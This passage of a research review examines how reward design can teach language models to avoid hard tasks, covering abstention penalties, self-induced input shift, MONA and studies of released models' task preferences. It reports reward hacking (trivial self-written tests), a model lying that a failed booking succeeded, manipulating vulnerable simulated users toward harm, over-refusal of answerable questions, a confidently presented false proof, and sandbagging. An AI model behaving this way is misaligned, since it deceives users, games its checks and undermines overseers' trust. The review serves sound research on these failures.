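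Most of the extra refusals without a penalty look like avoidance. The model with no penalty declined 15.8 percentage points more of the answerable questions than the model with a penalty of 1, and answered 11.1 points fewer correctly. If the two models were equally able, about 70% of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. That is close to the no-penalty model's 72% success rate on the questions it attempted, so the extra refusals were hardly concentrated on questions it would have gotten wrong.

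Even under the strongest penalty, the model still declined some answerable questions. When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training, the model declined only 0.5% of answerable questions and got 67.5% right, about ten percentage points more than the best version in the table. But it also declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions.

### Withholding answers after training

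Developers can avoid the collapse by making the model answer every question in training and deciding later which answers to withhold. Che and colleagues trained the model to give a confidence c along with each answer and scored it with

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence. On its own, it would also reward getting worse at hard questions. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 would average 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 would score 1. With the 2Y term, the first model averages 1.39 and comes out ahead. On the mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model refuse nearly everything, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

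TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select) leaves confidence out of the training reward. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else. A separate estimator then scored the confidence of each answer, and the system withheld answers below an adjustable cutoff. One estimator was a probe on the model's internal activations. Another sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed.

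TAPS and TruthRL were compared at a cutoff where both answered the same share of questions. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS with the probe had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about five points lower. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher on average.

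They also found that TruthRL beats a cutoff applied to the untrained model because it gives better answers to the questions it doesn't decline. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The untrained model would have answered incorrectly on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those the cutoff withheld using the sampling estimator.

The cutoff also gives developers more control over how often a model answers. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, developers can move from λ = 1 to λ = 3 by raising the cutoff from 50% to 75%, without retraining the model. When the TAPS study retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. In Wei and colleagues' own experiment, it varied by 18 points. The two studies used different questions, and only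 Wei and colleagues' models were given retrieved documents.

TAPS depends on a good confidence estimator, and training for accuracy can make confidence harder to estimate. On Llama 3.1 8B, this training often substantially weakened estimators based on the model's own probabilities or on agreement between samples. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training, which requires answers already marked correct or wrong.

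## Learners that can change how hard their inputs are

A model can earn more reward without answering any prompt better if its behaviour brings it easier prompts. In a conversation, its reply affects what the user asks next, and over months its answers affect who keeps using it, whereas answering or declining a question from a fixed dataset doesn't change the next question.

Let d(x) be the share of prompt x among the policy's inputs and v(x) the policy's average reward on it. The average reward is J = Σ d(x) v(x). If both factors depend on the parameters θ, the gradient has two parts:

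∇J = Σ d(x) ∇v(x) + Σ v(x) ∇d(x).

The first sum improves the answers to the prompts that arrive. The second shifts the mix towards prompts on which the policy already scores well. The second sum is zero when the policy does not affect which prompts arrive, as in training on a fixed dataset.

### A first reply that decides the follow-up

Suppose a user who wants help with a spreadsheet will ask a hard follow-up question if the reply is thorough and an easy one if it is superficial.

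| First reply | Its own average reward | Success rate on the follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Superficial | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If the policy gives each reply half the time, the average total is 1.3. When training credits the first reply with the whole total, the thorough reply has an average advantage of −0.2 and the superficial one +0.2, so training favours the superficial reply. Once the policy always gives that reply, success on follow-ups has risen from 60% to 90%, although the policy is no better at answering either follow-up question.

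Fitting a separate baseline to each prompt corrects for the difficulty of the prompt a reply answers, but not for the reply's effect on the difficulty of later prompts. Subtracting 0.3 on the hard follow-up and 0.9 on the easy one gives the second reply an average advantage of zero, but this affects only the second reply's update. The first reply's update uses the first prompt's baseline, which is the same for both first replies and so can't cancel the difference between their follow-ups.

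The incentive disappears if training credits each reply only with its own reward, because the superficial reply earns 0.6 and the alternative earns 0.8. Discounting the second reward weakens the incentive. If the second reward counts γ times as much as the first, the superficial reply earns more in total when 0.6γ > 0.2, or γ > 1/3.

Making the next input easier sometimes helps the user, as when the learner asks a question that draws out a missing detail. The gradient doesn't distinguish this kind of preparation from steering the user toward easier inputs, so removing the incentive for one removes it for both.

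### Unit tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, published the first systematic tests of whether learners exploit this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.

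Their unit tests are tiny tasks in which a learner can do better later by shifting its inputs now, but isn't supposed to. In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes all the variation in the other in the next round. Doing so adds at least 0.25 to the squared error each round, but lowers the total error in the long run if the other number's variance exceeds the added error.

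The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating costs the learner half a point now and adds one point to its next round, regardless of what it does in that round. That extra point works like a prompt offset that the learner can give itself. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner trained only on its current round's reward should learn to defect.

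Plain learners passed both tests almost every time, using ordinary gradient descent in the first and REINFORCE, with no credit for later rounds, in the second. Krueger and colleagues also tested learners with population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, these learners often failed, and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

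This happened even when selection followed every round and used only the latest reward. A settled cooperator scores 0 in that round and a settled defector −0.5, because each plays against its own past. The outer loop compares these raw scores without adjusting for the fact that the cooperator's round was worth a point more. This is the same error as ranking two models by their overall scores on different mixes of tasks, except that each learner has created its own mix. A cooperator that switches to defection scores +0.5 once, and selection copies it, but from the next round its own past defections lower its score.

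An outer loop can also reveal the incentive by optimizing over a longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop, and cooperation appeared again when the loop maximized the summed reward of several rounds, but not when it covered only one.

This failure can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward for each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, even with no credit for later rounds. Because the learner usually repeats its last move, these averages mostly compare cooperating after cooperation with defecting after defection. The failure required a contrived start, with a planted memory of a bad defection and a cooperative first state, and without one Q-learning always learned to defect.

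### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run one copy of the environment for each learner and rotate the learners through the copies, so the benefit of a cooperative move goes to whichever learner comes next. This reduced failures to near the level of plain learners in both tests, and no Q-learning run failed. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

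Swapping didn't help in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. A small network predicted which of ten article types each of ten user types would click. Showing users a type of article raised their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

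With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one user type typically dominated. The simulation produces some shift with any recommender, so comparing the two methods at equal accuracy is more informative. Population-based training caused more shift than plain training only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think swapping recommenders between copies of the environment failed because the copies drift apart, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next.

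### A language model that writes its own easy tests

These learners were tiny, but language models can exploit the same kind of incentive. In an experiment from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In the first step, the model earned a reward for writing valid, correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. In the second, it earned a reward for the share of those tests that its code passed.

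Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit from the second step back to the first, which taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. The model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), credits each step only with its own reward. The model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same rewards, with ten runs each, so the difference comes from passing credit back. The setup was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

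MONA also removes the incentive for useful preparation, unless the reward for the first step reflects how much it will help later. Farquhar and colleagues suggest having an overseer judge this in advance, without seeing the outcome. The results on population-based training suggest that a developer who trains with MONA but then keeps the version with the highest total reward could select for the behaviour that training had stopped encouraging.

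### Credit in training over whole conversations

Most recent work on conversations passes credit back to earlier turns. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses GRPO to train an agent on groups of complete conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user is also a trained model, but it stays fixed while the agent learns. In the basic form of this method, every turn in a conversation gets the same advantage, which compares the final result with the average for the opening task. A turn that makes the rest of the conversation easy therefore gets some of the credit when the conversation succeeds.

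Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, show how strongly the user affects the result. When they hid about 40% of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies, the success rate of a four-billion-parameter model trained with fully informative customers fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks.

STAGPO adds a baseline for each situation. Before every action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation, so the agent isn't penalized at that turn for a date that was lost earlier. On booking tasks with masked users, a two-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. STAGPO also began with a short round of supervised training, which GRPO lacked, but another method that began the same way reached only 57.9%.

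This finer baseline removes only the difficulty a reply inherits. In the spreadsheet example, the thorough and superficial replies start from the same situation, so comparing their later results still favours the superficial one. STAGPO also keeps the ordinary advantage for the whole conversation and adds the new advantage to it.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds credit based on the user's next reaction. A reply gains credit if the simulated user confirms or supplies requested information, and loses credit if the user challenges it or asks for clarification. The average success rate across nine test domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

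Reaction credit isn't passed further back, but it directly rewards a reply for the kind of turn that follows. A reply that lulls the user into agreement could earn as much credit as one that solves the problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the weight of this credit and still reward verified completion of the task.

### Users who are easy or hard to win over

User ratings include no such check on whether the task was done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on such ratings. The users were simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their backgrounds and opening messages, and other language models supplied the ratings and any follow-up messages. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the harmful behaviour.

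In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It could distinguish the two groups by descriptions of their character, but also by arbitrary cues, such as favourite colour when gameable users liked red and the others liked blue.

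In another version, both types of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. After training, 75% of conversations with gameable users, those who were easy to win over, were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users. The model was exploiting the gameable users, but it often misidentified them.

Williams and colleagues may have strengthened this effect by how they chose training examples. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples. Each opening message had only one conversation, so the selection compared ratings from different users. If it pooled gameable and non-gameable users, the 2% of users who were gameable could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples. Comparing each rating with a baseline for that user would remove this imbalance, but a gameable user would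 still rate encouragement above honest advice.

The mix of users was fixed and the model couldn't affect who came next, so targeting of this kind isn't auto-induced distributional shift. The two-turn experiments come closer. In one, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. By design, those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks and nudge users towards the harmful choice, which made it easier to get a high rating on the next turn.

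In the other, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. It learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, which replaces an impossible task with an easy one. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model steered users away from booking. Conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce significantly more harm than conversations of one or two turns, but training was unstable on the longer conversations, so this is weak evidence that they are safe.

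### Telling better answers from easier inputs

Real users can change what they ask or leave. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). In one comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. This could reflect better answers, easier follow-up requests or a model that avoids risky edits, as happened earlier in Composer's training.

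To separate better answers from easier inputs, developers can split the change in average reward. With d and v measured before training and d′ and v′ after it,

Σ d′v′ − Σ dv = Σ d(v′ − v) + Σ (d′ − d)v′.

The first sum on the right is the improvement on the original mix of prompts, and the second is the effect of the new mix. In the spreadsheet example, success on follow-ups rises by 0.3, all of it from the second sum. Developers could estimate the first sum by having both the old and the new model answer a saved sample of prompts, each with the conversation leading up to it.

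## Whether released models avoid hard requests

Experiments with abstention rewards and easier follow-up tasks show that training can teach a model to avoid difficulty, but not whether released models have learned to do so. A released model could decline a hard request, pick an easier task when it has a choice, or accept the request and then do less than the user asked.

### Fewer non-answers and more errors

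*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Seventeen were raw models, trained only to continue text. The other 15 had further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

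The questions came from five domains, each with its own measure of difficulty.

| Domain | Task | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | add two numbers of up to 100 digits | more carrying |
| Anagrams | unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | more letters |
| Geography | name the largest city within a given distance of another | a less well-known city |
| Science | answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | human difficulty ratings |
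| Transformations | reformat or edit a text | longer texts and more changes |

Zhou and colleagues put these measures on one scale by asking people how likely they thought a person was to fail. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives the expected percentage of failures for an average person. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 is rated about 35, and unscrambling a certain 16-letter word is rated about 97. The ratings are a reasonable guide to difficulty for the models too, because correct answers became less common as the ratings rose. The one clear exception was BLOOM's results on addition.

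Each model received every question in 15 different wordings, which produced about 4.2 million responses. Software sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A response counted as avoidant if the model explained why it wouldn't answer or produced text that contained no answer.

The models with further training gave more correct answers than the raw models, but they also gave more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4 and fell less, but still clearly, in the LLaMA family. It rose with difficulty in only a few combinations of model and domain, where the correlation was weak. These results are evidence against training having taught the models to avoid hard questions, since that should have made avoidance more common, especially on the hardest questions.

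A model can give more wrong answers without becoming worse at the questions it attempts. The table shows made-up results for 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Wrong among attempts | Wrong among answers that aren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 37.5% |
| Further trained | 50 | 5 | 45 | 47% | 90% |

The second model is right more often when it attempts an answer, yet it gives 15 more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues focus on the last column, which shows how often a model answers anyway when it can't answer correctly. This rate rose sharply in the real data. The increase matters to users because people in a separate study often accepted the models' wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognize as hard.

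The results are weaker evidence about learned caution than the word "avoidant" suggests. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that missed the question, such as an irrelevant continuation of the prompt. Further training that removed this taught the models to respond to questions, without necessarily making them less cautious. After further training, more of the remaining avoidance consisted of responses stating that the model didn't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues welcome this shift but found it inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

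The fall also can't be due to reinforcement learning alone. Of the 15 models with further training, only seven used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Six others, the BLOOM models, were trained only on example answers to many kinds of task, and they showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers wanted models to look diligent and usually penalized answers that hedged. Such penalties would encourage guessing, but the study didn't vary any rewards to test this.

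### Later models still answer too readily

In an online follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models also failed to decline tasks beyond their ability. The examples are anecdotal, so they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, suggest that models still differ in how often they abstain. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. The card for Claude Opus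 5 likewise reports that the model made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

Neither comparison shows a general move towards avoiding hard questions. But total abstention rates combine easy and hard questions, so separate results for each are needed to tell whether models avoid the hard ones.

### Offering a model two tasks

A model can answer every question it receives and still prefer easy ones. To test for this, Anthropic offers a model two tasks and tells it to complete whichever it prefers. Anthropic then computes an Elo rating for each task from many such choices. Elo ratings are the Bradley–Terry scores used in reward modelling, on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means the model would choose the higher-rated task ten times out of eleven.

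Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test of the model's preferences among artificial tasks, which were labelled easy, medium or hard and also varied in topic, type and expected impact. The choices included "opt out" tasks, such as doing nothing, whose average rating served as a neutral point. After 75 rounds of comparison, Opus 4 showed a weak preference for easier tasks. Its aversion to harm was much stronger. It rated 87.2% of harmful tasks below the neutral point, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact.

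About 90% of harmless tasks rated above opting out, so the weak preference for easy tasks didn't amount to a refusal to do hard ones. A model can prefer an easy task to a hard one and still prefer the hard one to doing nothing, so a user who offers only the hard task may never notice the preference.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview found the opposite preference with a different method. It used 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on real requests, and 50 rounds of comparison. Another language model rated each task's difficulty from 0, for a one-word answer, to 10, for research-level work. Mythos Preview tended to choose tasks rated as harder, and its correlation between difficulty and preference was the highest of all the models tested. This correlation appeared to rise with the models' general ability.

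The September 2026 card added an experiment that isolates difficulty better. Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differed only in difficulty and measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of reference tasks. Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred harder tasks, though less clearly than Mythos 5. It also disliked the hardest tasks more than Mythos 5 did.

| Model | How the card measured difficulty | Finding |
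|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | easy, medium or hard label | weak preference for easier tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | rating from 0 to 10 by a language model | highest correlation with difficulty of the models tested |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | versions of a task that differ only in difficulty | slight preference for harder tasks, but not for the very hardest |

The tasks and methods in the table changed along with the models, so the apparent shift from avoiding difficulty to seeking it may not reflect a change in the models themselves. Opus 4 might have looked different in the later tests. The trend within the Mythos Preview card is better evidence because it compares several models on the same tasks.

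### Whether models prefer difficulty itself

Harder tasks also tend to be more novel and complex. In the Mythos Preview test, difficulty ratings correlated at 0.76 with novelty ratings and 0.83 with complexity ratings. Suppose a model's preferences depend only on complexity and correlate with it at 0.40. They would then also correlate with difficulty at about 0.83 × 0.40 = 0.33, even though difficulty itself has no effect on them.

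Anthropic therefore interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Its follow-up tests support this. Mythos Preview liked inventing systems of music or mathematics as much as inventing languages, but the language task lost much of its appeal when the researchers reduced it to writing a simple vocabulary list. Mythos Preview also chose to design an art installation about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter, even though it called the filter more useful. Both kinds of task had been among the highest-rated for Opus 4.

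Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful, and tried two other wordings. Most of these rankings correlated with the original at 0.73 to 0.89, but the ranking by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48. So the model's preferences are fairly stable across wordings, and they differ from its judgment of which task would help most.

The same difficulty rating can also mean different chances of failure for different models. Suppose two models both like challenging tasks but avoid those they would fail more than 10% of the time. The weaker model might reach that limit at tasks rated 4 and the stronger one at tasks rated 7. The stronger model would then choose tasks with higher ratings, although both avoid likely failure equally. This could explain why the correlation between preference and difficulty rises with ability. Mythos 5.1's dislike of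 the hardest tasks also fits this explanation, but it could have other causes, such as less clear wording in those tasks.

A single number for each model can hide such a turning point. Suppose a model chooses between reference tasks and tasks at five increasing levels of difficulty, and it picks the latter 40%, 50%, 60%, 65% and 50% of the time. A straight line through these figures rises by 3.5 percentage points per level, which looks like a preference for hard tasks, even though the model chooses the hardest tasks less often than tasks one level easier. Anthropic's September card reports the whole curve as well as the slope, so readers can see such a drop. Measuring each model's success rate on the same tasks would show whether the turning point comes where the model starts to fail.

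### Tedium and length

Anthropic tested only its own models, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models had to carry out the task they chose, so the choice had a consequence.

One experiment offered two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and humorous expansions of made-up acronyms.

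Wang and colleagues estimated how the chance of choosing the shorter version depends on its length:

P(chose shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

where T is the average number of tokens that the shorter version takes, and a and b are fitted separately for each model and task. They averaged this chance over a range of lengths and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model chose the shorter version 70% of the time for tedious tasks and 40% for creative tasks, the gap would be 0.30. A model that merely wanted to write less would choose the shorter version equally often for both and have a gap near zero.

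Most models had a positive gap, and it tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the gap and a general index of ability was 0.83. Among the nine that don't reason first, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). With so few models, both figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first is about 0.4 to 0.96.

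In models that don't reason first, the larger gap came from choosing the shorter version of tedious tasks more often. In models that reason first, it also came from choosing the longer version of creative tasks more often. When Wang and colleagues gave the models free time and some software tools, the more capable ones used the tools more and covered more topics, so they weren't simply saving effort.

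A task can be tedious without being difficult. Converting the fortieth temperature in a list is as easy as converting the first, but a model that gets nearly every item right may still choose the shorter list. A hard proof may be short and not at all tedious. A model could therefore avoid long lists and choose hard proofs, which is roughly how Mythos Preview behaved in Anthropic's test.

Length can still make a task harder if the task counts as solved only when every item is right. At 99% accuracy per item, a model gets every item right 95% of the time on a list of five, about 45% of the time on a list of 80 and 20% of the time on a list of 160. Longer lists are therefore much harder by success rate, and a model might choose a shorter one to avoid a mistake. Creative tasks don't have such clear errors, so this could produce a gap between the two kinds of task.

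But avoiding mistakes doesn't explain the trend with ability. More capable models should make fewer errors per item, so if models avoided long lists mainly to prevent mistakes, the gap should shrink as they improve. Researchers could check this by comparing each model's choices with its error rate at each list length.

### Other questions that models pass over

In a second experiment, the same models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions were real ones from Quora. The models preferred to explain concepts and solve technical problems, and tended to avoid making ethical judgments and recommending products. Almost all the models liked one artificial category best. Wang and colleagues had written these questions to match what models produce when they can write about anything, which is usually something contemplative.

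The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. These questions are hard in a social sense. A model may be able to tell that a business plan is poor and still pass over the question.

This result is a correlation, and the models themselves labelled the questions. They agreed only moderately on the labels, and questions with unwelcome answers may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result shows why an experiment on avoidance should vary difficulty separately from whether the answer is unwelcome. If the hard questions in a test also tend to have unwelcome answers, models could avoid them for reasons unrelated to the chance of failure.

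A third experiment offered models tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional assignments. The models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. They agreed less with one another on these tasks than on the questions. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often each model could complete the tasks, so their results don't show whether the preferences follow success rates.

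### Working less hard after accepting a task

Users rarely let a model choose between tasks, so its preferences matter most if they affect how well it does the task it is given. Wang and colleagues say models might work less hard on tasks they would rather not do, but their experiments didn't test this. On the professional tasks, they cut off every answer after 300 tokens, which was too soon to judge its quality.

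In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work. Wang and colleagues, who cite the paper, report that this had no reliable effect. The result suggests that a model's choices may reveal little about its effort, but offering an incentive differs from assigning an unwanted task.

Lower success on unwanted tasks wouldn't be enough to show lower effort. Suppose a model prefers programming to real estate, and solves 80% of its programming tasks but 60% of its real estate tasks. It may be better at programming, and may prefer it for that reason. A better test would keep the work the same and change only the setting, such as by using the same calculation for laboratory measurements in one version and rents in the other. If the model reasoned less and made more errors in the version it would rather avoid, lower effort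 would be a plausible explanation.

A model can also accept a hard task and then avoid it by solving an easier problem. The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It noticed early that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove it anyway. After repeated failures, it switched to a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. It tried this approach 56 times and finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence. A count of refusals would miss this case because the model did give an answer.

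Anthropic chose this single example to illustrate a pattern in the model's internal activity, so it doesn't show how often such substitutions happen. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but such monitoring would catch a clear case more easily than a small drop in effort spread over many tasks.

### Skipping puzzles when guessing is free

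An informal test posted on an online forum was meant to distinguish avoidance from a reasonable fear of errors. Models received 20 hard puzzles and "lifelines" that let them skip some without penalty. Wrong guesses carried no penalty either, yet the models skipped a few puzzles, so they can't have done so to escape a penalty within the test.

The result is little more than a lead for further work. Offering lifelines may have suggested to the models that they should use them. Offering the same lifelines with easy puzzles would show how much of the skipping depends on difficulty. The models may also have learned in other settings that a wrong answer is worse than none, and applied this where it didn't matter.

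The test included only one base (raw) model, which isn't enough to show whether the habit comes from rewards or from the text that models learn from. The runs were also informal, and a difference of a few puzzles out of 20 can easily arise by chance. A model with a 15% probability of skipping each puzzle will usually skip between one and five in a single run.

### What would show that rewards caused avoidance

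Finding that a model reliably prefers easy tasks wouldn't show what caused the preference. Training on a fixed set of prompts doesn't directly reward a model for choosing easy ones, so any effect on its choices would have to carry over from behavior it does control, such as abstaining or steering a conversation.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are emergent because they don't follow obviously from what developers reward. For example, developers often reward models for completing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. But rewarding a model for doing tedious work well doesn't teach it to choose that work over something else, so the mismatch doesn't rule out training as the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from further training.

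The *Nature* study compared models before and after further training, using nine exact pairs from the LLaMA and BLOOM families. Both versions in each pair had learned from the same text, which rules out many other differences. But the further training changed examples, instructions and, for LLaMA, rewards all at once, so the comparison can show the combined effect of these changes but can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

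To isolate the effect of the rewards, developers would need to train two copies of one model, one with a correction for difficulty and one without, using the same prompts, verifier and amount of compute. They would then give both copies the same choices between tasks, including the option to decline. The tasks should match in length, topic and tedium, but differ in how often the model succeeded at them before training.

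Suppose both copies choose the harder task 50% of the time before training. After training, the copy without the correction chooses it 35% of the time and the copy with the correction 48%. That would suggest the uncorrected rewards made the model choose the harder task 13 percentage points less often. With 1,000 choices per copy, the standard error of this difference is only about 2 points. But two training runs can differ by much more than that by chance, so the experiment needs several runs of each kind. The copies should also be about equally capable when they make their choices, since preferences seem to change with ability.

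The type of correction matters too. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward leaves the expected update almost unchanged on a fixed set of prompts, so the two copies might well make the same choices. That result wouldn't rule out the model having learned avoidance in another way. A more revealing experiment would be to train models in conversations, crediting each reply either with its own reward alone or with the rewards of later turns as well. If only the second kind of training made models choose easier tasks elsewhere, the credit from later turns would clearly be the cause.

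None of these studies of released models makes this comparison. The closest evidence is the trivia experiment in which training on hard questions led a small model to refuse easy ones. It shows that rewards can cause avoidance, but it tested only whether the model answers, not which tasks it would choose.

Developers could first run an easier test on the models they already train. Anthropic interviews versions of its models at regular intervals during the training that follows pretraining, and asks each version the same 41 questions. Offering each version the same pairs of easy and hard tasks would show when a preference appears. If the preference were there at the start of this training, the training's rewards couldn't have created it. If it appeared soon after the model began to train on a particular kind of task, developers would know which rewards to change in a controlled experiment.
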